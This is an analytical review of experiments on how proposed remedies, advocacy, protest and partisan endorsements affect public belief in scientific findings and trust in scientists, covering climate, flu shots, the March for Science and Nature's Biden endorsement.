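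They also sorted participants by their values. "Hierarchical individualists" are comfortable with social rank and dislike restrictions on business, while "egalitarian communitarians" distrust inequality and favour collective responsibility. Kahan theorized that hierarchical individualists resist climate science because they see it as a condemnation of commerce and technology. Geoengineering relies on human ingenuity, which they admire, so he expected them to resist climate science less when scientists recommended geoengineering.

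The two groups were less divided over the study after reading about geoengineering than after reading about emission limits. Individualists rated it 0.17 standard deviations higher, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. Egalitarians rated it 0.20 standard deviations lower. The effect appeared in both countries but was larger in the United States.

The gap narrowed because each side moved towards the other, and slightly more than half of the movement came from egalitarians losing confidence in the study. Kahan and colleagues regard this as a success because they think good communication removes the hostile associations that divide people, whether or not anyone ends up more convinced. That is a reasonable goal for a democracy, but a scientist who wants more people to accept a finding would have gained nothing overall, because average ratings of the study barely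 differed between the three stories.

Participants who had read about geoengineering were about as divided over the study as those who had read about traffic lights. Among Americans, reading about emission limits increased the division beyond that level. The experiment therefore provides better evidence that an unwelcome remedy increases division than that a welcome one reduces it.

Overall concern about climate change was 0.13 standard deviations higher after the geoengineering story than after the one about traffic lights. This result goes against some scholars' warning that news of a technical fix would make people complacent. But the gap in concern between individualists and egalitarians did not change reliably.

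Skuce (2015) objected in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?* that the experiment's geoengineering story bore no relation to mainstream scientific opinion, or even to what advocates of geoengineering believe. He was writing for Skeptical Science, a website that answers arguments against climate science. Kahan's summary describes geoengineering as a supplement to restricting emissions, but the scientists in the story preferred it to stricter limits. Skuce's objection doesn't undermine the result as psychology, since people can react to a fictional story, but it makes the result less useful as advice for scientists, who couldn't honestly tell the public what participants read.

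### What else a remedy tells the reader

A reader who hears a remedy also learns something about the person proposing it. A Republican may reasonably give a warming forecast less weight when it comes from someone who wants a carbon tax than from someone who prefers free markets, because the forecast helps the case for the tax. This judgement doesn't depend on her own dislike of taxes, yet it would produce the same experimental result as solution aversion.

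The gun experiment has the same problem. A supporter of gun control who reads that looser gun laws would reduce break-ins may suspect that the gun lobby supplied exaggerated figures.

Readers can also infer from a remedy how serious the speaker thinks the problem is. A doctor who recommends surgery is probably more worried about a knee than one who recommends rest. So people who trust the speaker should expect more warming when the proposed remedy is a carbon tax than when it is new technology. Democrats did not react this way in Campbell and Kay's experiment. They may have thought both remedies equally drastic, or already expected at least the stated amount of warming. If Republicans did draw this inference, their dislike or distrust must have been strong enough to outweigh it.

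Kahan's design partly avoids the problem, because the scientists who recommended a remedy had no connection with the study. However, the stories differed in more than the remedy. The one about emission limits showed smokestacks and Indian women under a "SAVE THE CLIMATE" banner, while the one about geoengineering showed carbon scrubbers in a mountain wilderness and a vessel spraying clouds. Kahan and colleagues chose the pictures to strengthen the cultural message they were testing, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the policy and how much from the pictures.

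Zhou (2016) varied the speaker's identity separately from the message in an experiment on 478 Republicans and Republican-leaning independents. Participants read a paragraph, attributed to either a Republican former congressman or a Democrat, that linked climate change to free markets, national security, poverty or preparation for natural disasters. But every paragraph ended with a call for public action, so the experiment compared reasons for caring about climate change more than it compared remedies. A more direct test would present both a carbon tax and a market remedy, each proposed by speakers from both parties.

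An even better test would follow Thaler's *The Fake News Effect*, in which the direction of a message gives people no clue to whether it is true. Researchers could show participants a finding, then tell them that a computer had picked one remedy at random from a list. Participants could then infer nothing from the remedy about the scientists' politics or how serious the scientists thought the problem was. If Republicans assigned the carbon tax still expected less warming than Republicans assigned other remedies, dislike of the tax would be the best remaining explanation.

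Recommending even a remedy that few people would hate may affect how people see the speaker. *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists* cites a 2020 study by Palm, Bolsen and Kingsland in which people trusted climate scientists less after reading that individuals or governments needed to change what they do.

### Later tests

*Not My Pandemic* reports an experiment on 438 Americans in which conservatives were more likely to dismiss the risks of COVID-19 when the text they read highlighted government regulation as a remedy. This result supports Campbell and Kay, who had not studied the pandemic. Liberals who read about market remedies became less willing to support emergency authorisation of vaccines, but this does not show that they doubted the risks, because a person can fear the virus and still oppose rushing a vaccine.

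Findings that Republicans and Democrats react differently need some caution. Fesenfeld, Beiser-McGrath and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic mapping of climate and environmental framing experiments*, re-analysed ten studies that reported such differences, and many of the differences did not hold up once they allowed for omitted interaction bias. Suppose Republicans in a sample are older than Democrats, and older people in both parties react badly to talk of regulation. In an analysis that looks only at party, the effect of age will look like an effect of party. Because researchers can randomly assign the remedy, a comparison among Republicans, such as 22% against 55%, can still show that the remedy had an effect on them. It is harder to show that they reacted because of their politics, which researchers cannot randomly assign.

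A larger experiment on motives in general, with about 4,000 American participants, also counts against a strong version of the theory. A journal accepted the plan before the researchers collected the data. They expected motivated reasoning to help explain why so many people deny climate change, but found no evidence that it did. This makes it less likely that wishful thinking accounts for most climate denial. It doesn't refute Campbell and Kay, because the experiment wasn't designed to test dislike of particular remedies.

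The size of the effect is also uncertain. By a common conversion, a rise from 22% to 55% is equivalent to about 0.8 standard deviations, whereas Kahan's individualists moved by 0.17. The studies used different outcomes and remedies, so their results need not match, but small experiments that reach publication often exaggerate their effects, and Kahan's larger sample is probably the better guide. To have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.17, an experiment would need about 540 Republicans for each remedy, far more than Campbell and Kay had in any one experiment. Repeating their climate experiment on that scale, with a group that reads about no remedy, would be more useful than extending the research to another new topic.

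### Should scientists name a remedy their audience likes?

Kahan and colleagues think an unwelcome remedy makes people doubt the problem. They recommend showing people solutions that fit their values, whatever their outlook, and Campbell and Kay's results seem to support this advice. Success could mean that people believe the finding more, that they support an effective policy, or only that they say they agree.

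The evidence that an unwelcome remedy makes people doubt the problem is weak. In Kahan's experiment, people told nothing about climate remedies were no more divided over the study than people told of a recommendation for geoengineering. Kahan and colleagues reply that the control group has no real-life equivalent, because people always hear about climate change while arguing about what to do. That is fair for climate change, where most Americans already have a carbon tax or something like it in mind. It is less convincing for a new finding that nobody has connected with a policy, because a scientist can leave the remedy out.

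In one American experiment, four favourable ways of framing climate change also had little or no effect on belief that humans are causing it. A message denying human-caused climate change did lower that belief, especially among conservatives.

A remedy that attracts one group can put off another. A scientist speaking to a chamber of commerce may not mind that her remedy would make her less convincing to egalitarians, but on national television she would be speaking to both groups.

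We know even less about support for effective policy. Kahan and colleagues measured how people judged the study and the risk, but not whether they would vote for any law. A Republican who accepts the warming forecast because it was presented with green technology may be no more willing to pay a carbon tax, and she may go back to doubting the forecast when the next article proposes one. Participants in these experiments answered soon after reading, so we don't know how long any change lasts. Some researchers have found that telling people what individuals can do about a problem reduces their support for policies that would change the whole system. A scientist who presents the most comfortable remedy could therefore convince people of the problem while reducing their support for the policy most likely to solve it.

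Some of the change may also be only in what people say. A low forecast in a survey has no consequences for the person giving it, so someone annoyed by a carbon tax may give one in protest while privately expecting more warming. Researchers could check this by showing people one remedy or the other and then paying them for correct answers. Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked yet, but researchers could ask how much the planet has warmed since 1980.

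Listing several remedies that specialists take seriously, including unpopular ones, is more honest than picking the one an audience will like. A business owner who reads about a carbon tax, nuclear power and research into cheaper batteries can see that believing the climate forecast doesn't commit her to the tax. The list corrects a bad bridge premise without hiding anything from her, much as a biology teacher can describe several views of God's role in evolution. It also reveals less about the scientist's politics than a single recommendation would. Neither Campbell and Kay nor Kahan tested such a list, although doing so would need only one more group of participants.

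## Do scientists lose credibility when they recommend policies or join protests?

A scientist who recommends an unwelcome remedy may make people doubt her as well as the problem. *Advocacy*, a study that draws on interviews with 47 climate scientists, describes the fear that the public might believe scientists less, and that other scientists might question whether an advocate can still do objective work. Since 2014, researchers have tested the first of these fears in experiments whose results seem to contradict each other. Taking a stand raised the scientist's credibility in some experiments, lowered it in others, and made little difference in the rest.

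The earlier experiments were about *advocacy*, which means publicly recommending a course of action, usually through conventional channels such as an interview or newspaper article. Several later ones were about *activism*, which means direct public action such as marching or blocking a railway line.

### What people say they want

In one survey, 74% of Americans and 70% of Germans said climate scientists should actively advocate for specific climate policies. *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures from *Majority of German citizens, US citizens and climate scientists support policy advocacy* (Cologna, Knutti and colleagues, 2021).

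Support is lower when the question is about scientists in general. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 51% of Americans wanted scientists to take an active role in policy debates, including 67% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans (cited in Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026, *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*). In a survey of 68 countries reported by Cologna (2025), 54% of people supported advocacy by scientists and 20% opposed it. Average trust in scientists was not low in any of those countries.

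People answering these questions can imagine whatever policy they like, so their approval doesn't show how they would react to a particular recommendation. Cologna, Knutti and colleagues came closer to testing that by asking about a hypothetical scientist. People thought she was less objective if she advocated for policies, but no less honest or trustworthy, and they were more inclined to think she was acting in society's interest. These judgements are consistent, since a patient can know that her doctor firmly favours vaccination and still trust him to describe the side effects accurately.

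Trust also depends on what people expect of scientists. In an experiment, Rabinovich, Morton and Birney led some participants to believe that climate scientists mostly want to inform the public, and others that they mostly want to persuade it. Participants trusted a scientist more when her message, whether informative or persuasive, matched the motive they had been led to expect. If most of the public already expects climate scientists to advocate, advocacy may do little harm to their credibility.

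### Dr Wilson makes a recommendation

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University asked over 1,200 American adults to read a biography and a single Facebook post by a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson. The post had six versions, ranging from information about climate science to endorsements of specific policies. *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, an article in The Conversation by one of the researchers, describes the experiment.

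Wilson's credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power plants. Trust in climate scientists as a group did not change in any version. Kotcher and colleagues concluded that climate scientists have "considerable latitude" to advocate. dana1981 (2017) quotes this phrase with approval in *Scientists can be advocates and maintain scientific credibility*. Simon Donner, a climate scientist, welcomed the study in a commentary but warned his colleagues not to treat it as permission to say anything they liked.

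The nuclear result has at least two possible explanations. Many people dislike nuclear power, and some of them may have thought less of Wilson for recommending it. Readers may also have found him less credible for going beyond his expertise, whatever their view of nuclear power. The choice between nuclear plants and other energy sources depends partly on construction costs, waste and accident risks, which a climate scientist doesn't study.

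Several of the same researchers then used Wilson in a study covering more topics. In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) showed 2,453 Americans an extract from a newspaper article in which he described the dangers of flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. In one version he only described the dangers. In a second he added a mild proposal, such as signs about handwashing or tax rebates for solar panels. In a third he called for something more intrusive, such as compulsory annual flu shots or limits on building near the coast.

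Participants rated Wilson's credibility on an eight-point scale. Calling for compulsory flu shots lowered his score by 0.38 points, or about 0.27 standard deviations. Calling for solar rebates, severe weather alerts or limits on coastal building raised it by 0.26 to 0.29 points, and the other four proposals did not reliably lower it.

About 200 people read each version, so each comparison has a margin of error of roughly a quarter of a point. The more intrusive climate proposal made almost no difference on average (0.01), but the experiment could easily have missed a small loss. The gains are less certain than the loss over flu shots, because Beall and colleagues made eight comparisons and the gains were barely statistically significant.

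Beall and colleagues thought that the topic and the particular proposal mattered more than how controversial the proposal was, but their own figures suggest that controversy mattered too. Before the experiment, 202 other people had rated the four intrusive proposals for controversy. They rated flu shots the most controversial, followed by the climate proposal, restrictions on medical marijuana, and coastal building. The effects on Wilson's credibility followed the same order, at −0.38, 0.01, 0.17 and 0.26. Four proposals would fall in this order by chance one time in 24, and the mild proposals showed no such pattern, so this is only a hint. It fits a research review summarised in Scimex's *Distrust in climate scientists comes from a minority*, which found that general calls for climate action are safe, while the effect of recommending a specific policy depends on how popular the policy is.

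Participants also said what they thought had motivated Wilson. When he proposed compulsory flu shots, they were less likely to think he wanted to inform or serve the public, and more likely to think his political views had motivated him. But among people who read about the same topic, those who thought he was trying to persuade them rated him at least as highly as the others did. Those who thought he wanted to serve the public rated him much higher than those who didn't.

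Participants noticed that Wilson was advocating, but they seem to have cared more about whose interests he had in mind. This suggests that listeners do not simply discount anyone they identify as an advocate. The evidence about motives is weaker than the evidence about the proposals, because Beall and colleagues could not randomly assign the motives participants attributed to Wilson, and someone who already likes him will probably credit him with good intentions.

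### Garden tiles

The clearest gain from advocacy appeared in a Dutch experiment on an uncontroversial topic. Van Sebille and colleagues wrote two versions of an article from a website where scientists answer the public's questions about climate, both explaining the benefits of replacing garden tiles with plants. The neutral version kept to the facts. In the other, a fictional professor told readers to "get rid of those garden tiles!", suggested financial aid for people who wanted greener gardens, and said he had removed all the tiles from his own.

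Each of the 996 respondents read one version. They rated the professor highly in both versions, between 5.1 and 5.3 out of 7 on average, but slightly higher when he advocated. The reported p-value of 0.005 implies a difference of about 0.18 standard deviations, close to Wilson's gain from recommending solar rebates. In particular, respondents rated the professor as more sensitive when he advocated, but not significantly more expert, competent or trustworthy.

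We can't tell how much of this gain came from the advice, because the advocating professor also sounded friendlier, admitted that the effects of climate policy are hard to calculate, and had followed his own advice. Earlier research by Shahzeen Attari and colleagues showed that people found a climate scientist much less credible if she had a large carbon footprint, so the professor's own garden may have helped him. A personal tone doesn't always help. *Narratives of hope and concern* (van Eck and van der Meer, 2025) reports an experiment on 882 Americans in which expressing emotion or telling a personal story did not significantly lower a climate scientist's credibility, and combining them raised it only when the emotion matched the story.

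Advocacy didn't make respondents feel more called to act. Those with mostly tiled gardens, who had the most to change, seemed slightly more moved by the neutral version, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

### Marches and arrests

Protesting may put a scientist's credibility at greater risk than recommending policies does, because many people think of activists as militant and self-righteous. Ronald Friedman (2024) had American undergraduates read an article about "wind stilling", a decline in average wind speeds linked to climate change. They thought the danger to humanity was greater when the scientist in the article had engaged in civil disobedience than when the scientist had only urged people to act, and they found the scientist no less credible. Most of the students leaned left and favoured environmental action, so the result may not apply to the wider public.

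Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, ran a much larger experiment as a registered report, meaning a journal reviewed their plan before they collected the data. Each of their 2,856 American participants read a news article about a protest against offshore drilling. The protest was either a legal march or a blockade that led to arrests. In some versions only ordinary citizens took part. In others an environmental scientist, Dr Alex Fraser, endorsed the protest or joined it.

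Dablander and colleagues reported Bayes factors, which measure how many times more likely the data are under one hypothesis than under another. For trust in environmental scientists generally, the data were 38 times more likely if Fraser's role made no difference than if it did, which is very strong evidence that it made none. For trust in Fraser himself, the factor was only 1.85, which is weak evidence that joining the protest did not reduce trust more than endorsing it. If anything, participants trusted him slightly more when he joined.

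Participants were no more opposed to drilling when a scientist endorsed or joined the protest, and they did not pledge climate charities a larger share of a $100 prize they might win.

In their first study, however, Thürmer and colleagues found that people judged an activist scientist slightly less favorably than a neutral one. The 491 American participants read profiles of two environmental scientists, one who attended rallies and wrote to politicians and one who gave talks and interviews as a "neutral expert". They rated the activist 5.44 out of 7 for competence and the other scientist 5.65, a difference of 0.15 standard deviations. They also thought the activist slightly more hypocritical, but agreed with the two scientists' comments about equally.

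In the second study, 636 Americans read about a scientist whom police had arrested for trying to block trains carrying plastic goods or gas, and about another who taught students and organised lectures. The losses were much larger than in the first study. Ratings of expertise fell from 6.24 to 5.42 out of 7, or 0.63 standard deviations. Confidence in the scientist's findings fell from 8.15 to 6.71 on a scale from 0 to 10, or 0.54 standard deviations. Trust in other scientists working on the same subject fell by 0.25. Participants were also less willing to save energy or buy sustainable products after reading about the activist. In their abstract, Thürmer and colleagues describe the losses from activism as small, which is a fair description only of the first study.

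### Why the results differ

The experiments differed in topic and, more importantly, in whom they compared the outspoken scientist with. They also differed in design. In a between-person design, each participant sees one version and researchers compare groups, while in a within-person design, each participant rates both versions.

| Experiment | Topic | Comparison | Design | Scientist's credibility | Other outcomes |
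|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kotcher and colleagues | Climate change | Six posts, from information to specific policies | Between-person | Lower only for nuclear plants | No change in trust in climate scientists |
| Beall and colleagues | Flu, marijuana, severe weather, climate change | Information alone, or with a mild or intrusive proposal | Between-person | −0.27 SD for compulsory flu shots; about +0.2 SD for three other proposals | Perceived motives varied with the proposal |
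| van Sebille and colleagues | Greening gardens | Neutral or advocating article | Between-person | About +0.18 SD | No greater sense of being called to act |
| Dablander and colleagues | Offshore drilling | Endorsing or joining a protest; citizens alone as a control for other outcomes | Between-person | No clear difference between endorsing and joining | No change in trust in the field or policy support |
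| Thürmer and colleagues, Study 1 | Recycling and energy use | Conventional activism or neutral public communication | Within-person | Competence −0.15 SD | No clear change in agreement with the comment |
| Thürmer and colleagues, Study 2 | Consumer products and energy use | Civil disobedience or teaching and research | Within-person | Expertise −0.63 SD | Confidence in findings −0.54 SD; trust in the field −0.25 SD |

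Studies of protests disagree largely because they make different comparisons. Dablander and colleagues compared a scientist who joined a protest with one who endorsed it, while Thürmer and colleagues compared an activist with a scientist who had taken no stand. If most of the loss of credibility comes from taking any political stand at all, the first comparison would miss it, because both scientists had taken one.

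They also reused Friedman's description of the arrested scientist and some of his questions. Their participants rated the arrested scientist's credibility at 6.71, fairly close to the 6.11 from Friedman's students. According to Thürmer and colleagues, Friedman's experiment lacked a comparison with an uninvolved scientist, whom their own participants rated at 8.15.

However, the uninvolved scientist's profile was also more favorable in other ways. Participants learned that she taught undergraduates and graduate students, brought together researchers from different fields, and answered questions with "evidence-based information". The activist's profile included nothing about teaching or how she handled evidence. Some of the gap in perceived expertise may therefore be due to these details rather than the activism. A fairer test would use the same profile for both scientists and add the arrest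 to only one.

Each person rated more than one profile, which may have widened the gap further. Someone who reads about a lecturer and then about a scientist under arrest can easily guess what the study is testing, and may exaggerate the contrast. Outside an experiment, people rarely see the two side by side. Thürmer and colleagues have made their data public, so other researchers can check how large the gap is using only the first profile each person rated.

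The conflicting results on trust in the field are harder to explain, because Dablander and colleagues did have a control group without Fraser for that question. One possible reason is that their participants hardly noticed him. When asked to summarise the article, only 29% of those who had read about Fraser mentioned a scientist endorsing or joining the protest. The text in the other experiment focused on the scientist. Another possible reason is that the two teams asked about different fields. Most Americans already have an opinion of environmental scientists, and one more protester won't change it much. Few have thought about scientists who study the greenhouse gas emissions of consumer products, so reading about one may strongly affect their opinion of the field.

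It is less clear whether political outlook changes the effect. In Thürmer's second study, losses were larger among right-leaning participants and those with little trust in science. Respondents in van Sebille and colleagues' study rated the advocate slightly lower than the neutral professor if they worried less about the climate, and slightly higher if they worried more. But political outlook did not explain Beall's results, and Dablander and colleagues found strong evidence that Fraser's role affected trust in environmental scientists similarly across parties.

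Nearly all of these samples were American. Thürmer and colleagues note that in the United States, people who trust science are much more likely to want scientists involved in policy, but this relationship is weaker or reversed in some other countries. Dablander and colleagues cite a comparison of several countries in which activism raised scientists' credibility in some and lowered it in none.

### Does anyone stop believing the finding?

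Most of these results concern people's opinions of the scientist rather than their belief in the findings. Participants in Beall's experiment read that flu contributes to pneumonia and premature death, then rated Wilson's intelligence, honesty and concern for society. A reader annoyed by compulsory flu shots could have rated him poorly and still believed the claim about pneumonia. As Young and de‐Wit found with newspapers, a source can gain or lose credibility without a detectable change in how much its next claim persuades people.

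Thürmer's second study, which found a large drop in confidence, comes closer to measuring acceptance, because participants said how far they trusted the scientist's conclusions. But they never learned what those conclusions were, so they had to predict their trust with little to go on except her conduct. If they had seen a result and the data behind it, her arrest might have mattered less. The first study didn't present a result either. It measured agreement with a statement in which the scientist described her work and public activities, so it can't show that conventional activism leaves belief in findings intact.

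In the Dutch experiment, almost everyone thought the article was based on scientific research, whichever version they had read. Respondents noticed that the advocating version contained more of the author's opinions but did not conclude that it was less scientific, which is mildly reassuring about acceptance of the finding. Van Sebille and colleagues did not ask whether respondents believed that greener gardens would cool Dutch cities. They could have added one question that gave everyone the estimated temperature change and asked for their own estimate.

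Friedman did ask about a specific phenomenon, wind stilling, and his students thought it more dangerous when the scientist had engaged in civil disobedience. They may have reasoned that nobody risks a criminal record over a minor problem. If so, they took the protest as evidence that the problem was serious. It would be weaker evidence to an audience that thinks protesters enjoy being arrested.

A survey of Americans just before and after the 2017 March for Science found that liberals' attitudes to scientists improved and conservatives' worsened. Attitudes to scientific research did not polarise in the same way.

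A scientist's credibility depends more on what she recommends than on whether she makes a recommendation. Endorsing a popular measure probably won't hurt her credibility and may help it a little. Endorsing a compulsory or widely disliked measure can reduce it somewhat, and an arrest can reduce it more, at least among people who would otherwise have known her only as a teacher and researcher. She may still think the policy is worth that loss. But the experiments give her little reason to expect that her involvement will win people over, since participants did not become more opposed to drilling or more willing to remove their patios.

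Protesters often also want to draw attention to a problem. A blockade may put a finding on the evening news, where it reaches people who would never have read the paper. None of these experiments could measure that benefit, because the researchers paid or invited every participant to read about the scientist.

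## Does taking sides in party politics cost scientists trust?

The fictional Dr Wilson recommended nuclear plants and flu shots, which a person in either party could like or dislike, but he never told anyone how to vote. Some real scientists are more openly political. In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president, and many researchers argue about politics on social media. When a scientist who studies glaciers backs a party, her audience can guess what she thinks about taxes, abortion and immigration.

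### How political are academics on Twitter?

In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) used language models to classify what 97,737 American academics posted on Twitter between 2016 and 2022 about abortion rights, climate action, immigration, income redistribution and racial equality. About 44% of the academics took a side on at least one of these topics, compared with 7% of other American users. The share was highest among social scientists (65%) and lowest among medical researchers (38%).

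However, taking a side on an issue isn't the same as supporting a party. A climate scientist who wrote once in seven years that emissions should fall would count towards the 44%. The sample also covers only about one in seven of America's research-active academics, and academics on Twitter may be unusually keen to share their opinions.

### Five invented scientists

Alabrese and colleagues showed each of 1,704 Americans profiles of five fictional scientists. Each profile gave the scientist's gender, field, rank and university, along with a Twitter bio and a real tweet that together suggested the scientist's politics. Respondents rated the credibility of the scientist and of the scientist's research from 0 to 10, and said how willing they would be to read an opinion piece by someone similar.

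The table compares respondents' credibility ratings for each partisan scientist with those for the neutral one. People who lean towards a party count as members of it.

| Scientist's profile | All respondents | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Democrat | −11% | About the same | −26% |
| Moderate Democrat | −7% | About the same | −16% |
| Moderate Republican | −9% | −18% | +3% |
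| Strong Republican | −39% | −60% | −12% |

Respondents were also 42% less willing to read the strong Republican and 11% less willing to read the strong Democrat.

On average, people found neutral scientists the most credible, which is the result Alabrese and colleagues stress, but this did not hold within each party. Democrats rated Democratic scientists about as highly as neutral ones, and Republicans rated a moderate Republican scientist slightly higher than a neutral one. The strongly Republican scientist was the only one who clearly lost credibility with members of their own party.

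The averages therefore depend on who was in the sample, which had 940 Democrats and 745 Republicans. Weighting each party's reaction by its share of the sample reproduces the first column almost exactly. With equal numbers from each party, the strong Republican would have lost about 36% and the strong Democrat about 13%.

Part of the large remaining difference between the two may come from the tweets, which covered different topics. According to Alabrese and colleagues, the strong Republican's tweet could have suggested expertise in medicine, while the moderate Democrat's suggested science or engineering. A separate group of 98 people mostly recognised the politics of each profile, but that doesn't show that the tweets were equally sensible or polite. A reader who thinks a tweet gets the medicine wrong has a reason to doubt its author regardless of party.

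In a smaller experiment, 135 journalists saw only the bios. They still rated the strong Republican 33% less credible than the neutral scientist and were 40% less willing to feature the Republican's opinion piece, so the tweets can't be the whole explanation. They rated the strong Democrat 5% less credible, which could easily be chance. Most of the journalists were liberal, and the conservatives marked the Democrat down by 18% or more. If journalists choose their experts this way, the public will hear less from Republican scientists.

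Each respondent rated all five profiles, which might have exaggerated the contrast between them, as it may have done in Thürmer and colleagues' study of activists. But the results were similar in every round, including the first, when respondents had seen only one scientist. A new sample of about 2,000 people gave nearly the same results, but they read the same tweets, so we can't tell from this replication how much the results depended on those tweets. In a later discussion paper, *Politicized scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2025) reach the same conclusion with a total of 4,000 American respondents.

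Scientists seem to overestimate how much trust they lose by expressing political opinions. When Alabrese and colleagues asked 128 researchers to guess the loss, the average guess was 30%, while the average loss across the four partisan profiles was about 17%.

### When the finding suits one party

A scientist can stay out of party politics and still report a result that one party likes and the other doesn't. Alabrese and colleagues tested this by showing each of their 1,704 respondents another profile, of an economist. In one version, the economist tweeted about game theory. In a second, the tweet was about a study that linked restrictive immigration policies to worse health and a higher risk of death among migrants. Two more versions kept the tweet about migrants and added either "Advocate for Equality" or "Proud Patriot" to the economist's bio.

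Republicans rated the economist 12% less credible for the migrant study than for the game theory work, even without a political bio. An "Advocate for Equality" bio lowered their rating by about another 5%, while a "Proud Patriot" bio raised it by about 5%. Democrats rated the economist 8.6% more credible for the migrant study. The left-leaning bio raised their rating by another 1.7%, and the right-leaning one lowered it by 8.6%.

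For Republicans, the topic of the research mattered more than the bio. An economist who keeps politics out of her bio will still lose some of their trust if she tweets about that topic. However, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg's *Instructions of "Politicized Scientists"* shows that the tweet called the policies "hostile environment policies", a phrase that already criticises them. A tweet about "strict immigration rules" might have lowered trust less.

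The Democrats' reaction is also hard to reconcile with the idea that people find speakers more credible when they speak against their own side. A patriotic economist who reports that strict immigration policies harm migrants seems to do this, yet Democrats found him less credible than an egalitarian one. They may have judged him as a member of the other camp, without considering what he had to gain from the result. Or they may not have taken "Proud Patriot" as a sign of his views on immigration.

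### *Nature* endorses Joe Biden

In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) tested what happens when a leading scientific journal takes sides, whereas Alabrese and colleagues studied individuals. In the summer of 2021, he recruited 4,260 Americans and randomly assigned half to read a summary of *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden, with a screenshot of the original. The summary included the journal's criticism of Donald Trump's handling of the pandemic. The other half read about *Nature*'s new visual design. Zhang then compared the two groups, excluding the roughly 9% who preferred a candidate other than Biden or Trump.

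The endorsement lowered Trump supporters' trust that *Nature* is well informed by 0.85 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 20th. Their trust in its impartiality fell by 0.63. Among Biden supporters, trust that it is well informed rose by only 0.11, and trust in its impartiality didn't clearly change. Trump supporters also trusted American scientists in general slightly less, by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations.

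The endorsement also affected which articles Trump supporters asked for. While the Delta variant was spreading, Zhang offered participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants. They could choose articles from *Nature*, the Mayo Clinic, news websites, any combination of these, or none. Among Trump supporters, 37% of those who had read about the new design asked for *Nature*'s article, compared with about 23% of those who had read about the endorsement. Biden supporters' requests barely changed. People who didn't choose *Nature* could still have learned about vaccines from the Mayo Clinic, but the result shows that Trump supporters' distrust was more than anger expressed in a survey.

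Before the experiment, Zhang asked participants how likely they thought it was that *Nature* had endorsed a candidate. Trump supporters who had thought it not at all likely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were certain it had endorsed one. This suggests that many of them learned something about the journal and revised their opinion of it. If the message had merely put them in a hostile mood, their earlier expectations shouldn't have mattered so much.

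The experiment shows that an endorsement can damage trust, but not how much *Nature*'s did in 2020. Most people don't read *Nature*, and many probably never heard of the endorsement. Zhang also measured trust only once, shortly after people read the message, so the effect may have faded within days.

Later experiments had similar results. *Presidential candidate endorsements by scientific journals decrease trust in science* (Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 6,281 participants, covering several journals and both the 2020 and 2024 elections. Participants read a neutral description of a journal, either alone or with extracts from its endorsement. According to Pielke's summary in *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions*, trust in science fell among moderates as well as conservatives and hardly changed among liberals. The drop among moderates matters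 because it means the loss of trust isn't confined to people who support the candidate the journal rejected.

### The journal's reply

The editors of *Nature* responded to Zhang's study in an editorial the same week. They argued that "it becomes important to speak up" when candidates have a record of causing harm, dismiss facts and threaten scholars' independence (Washington Times, 2023). They added that "inaction has costs, too", and that they would endorse again when necessary. They endorsed Kamala Harris in 2024.

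Zhang replied that his data didn't support the point about inaction. He had asked participants whether Biden or Trump would handle the pandemic better and make better use of science, and found little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's mind. Washington Policy Center's *Editors of the journal Nature follow the evidence* concludes that silence is the best option if an endorsement damages the journal without affecting the election.

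That argument is strong but incomplete. Zhang ran his experiment nine months after the election, when nearly everyone had made up their minds about both men, so he couldn't measure how the endorsement affected undecided voters in October 2020. The editors could also say that a journal should speak against a threat to science whether or not anyone listens. Zhang's results can't refute that, because it is a claim about the journal's duty. But anyone who defends the endorsement on those grounds should accept that the journal probably lost trust because of it, and shouldn't claim that it helped Biden.

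Pielke, a long-standing critic of partisan advocacy by scientific institutions, thinks these institutions have more to lose from it than individual scientists do. He recalls a 2006 interview in which he asked Frank Press, president of the National Academy of Sciences in the 1980s, why the Academy never studied Ronald Reagan's plan for a missile defence system. Press said that roughly 60% of its members had signed a petition against the plan, so politicians would have dismissed any report, however balanced the committee. This account rests on one man's memory of a decision made decades earlier. If Press was right, the public lost a finding altogether, and experiments that ask people to rate a scientist would not detect that kind of loss.

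### The March for Science

The scientists who joined the March for Science in April 2017 did not endorse a candidate, and the organisers said the march was political but not partisan. More than 100 scientific organisations supported it. However, Pielke cites a survey at three of the marches in which only one of 110 scientists was a Republican and about 72% were Democrats.

The political scientist Matthew Motta (2018) surveyed people before and after the March for Science. Liberals' and conservatives' attitudes toward scientists moved apart, but their attitudes toward scientific research did not diverge in the same way. Conservatives seem to have changed their opinion of the marchers more than their opinion of the marchers' work.

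Motta studied a real event instead of an invented profile, so his study complements the experiments. But he couldn't randomly assign people to hear about the march, so other news during those weeks, such as an argument over the new president's science budget, could have pushed liberals and conservatives apart. His result would be weak evidence alone, but it is more believable because it matches the findings of Zhang and of Alabrese and colleagues.

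### Why might a party cost more than a policy?

John Kotcher's experiment found that a climate scientist could recommend most policies without losing credibility. To explain why his own result differed, Zhang cites Simon Donner's idea that advocacy runs along a scale, with telling people how to vote near the far end. The scale describes the difference more than it explains it, and there are at least two plausible explanations.

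One difference between backing a party and backing a policy is that a party covers more topics. If a scientist recommends solar rebates, a sceptical listener has a reason to doubt what the scientist says about solar power, but not about flu. If the scientist backs the Democrats, a Republican may suspect them on any subject that divides the parties, and by 2021 those subjects included vaccines.

The second is that an endorsement has less to do with the science. A listener can easily see why the danger of flu would lead a flu researcher to recommend a flu shot, even if she disagrees. But to recommend a vote for Biden, he also needs views on the economy, foreign policy and much else, and he knows no more about those subjects than she does. She may reasonably conclude that he is speaking as a Democrat and not as an expert on flu.

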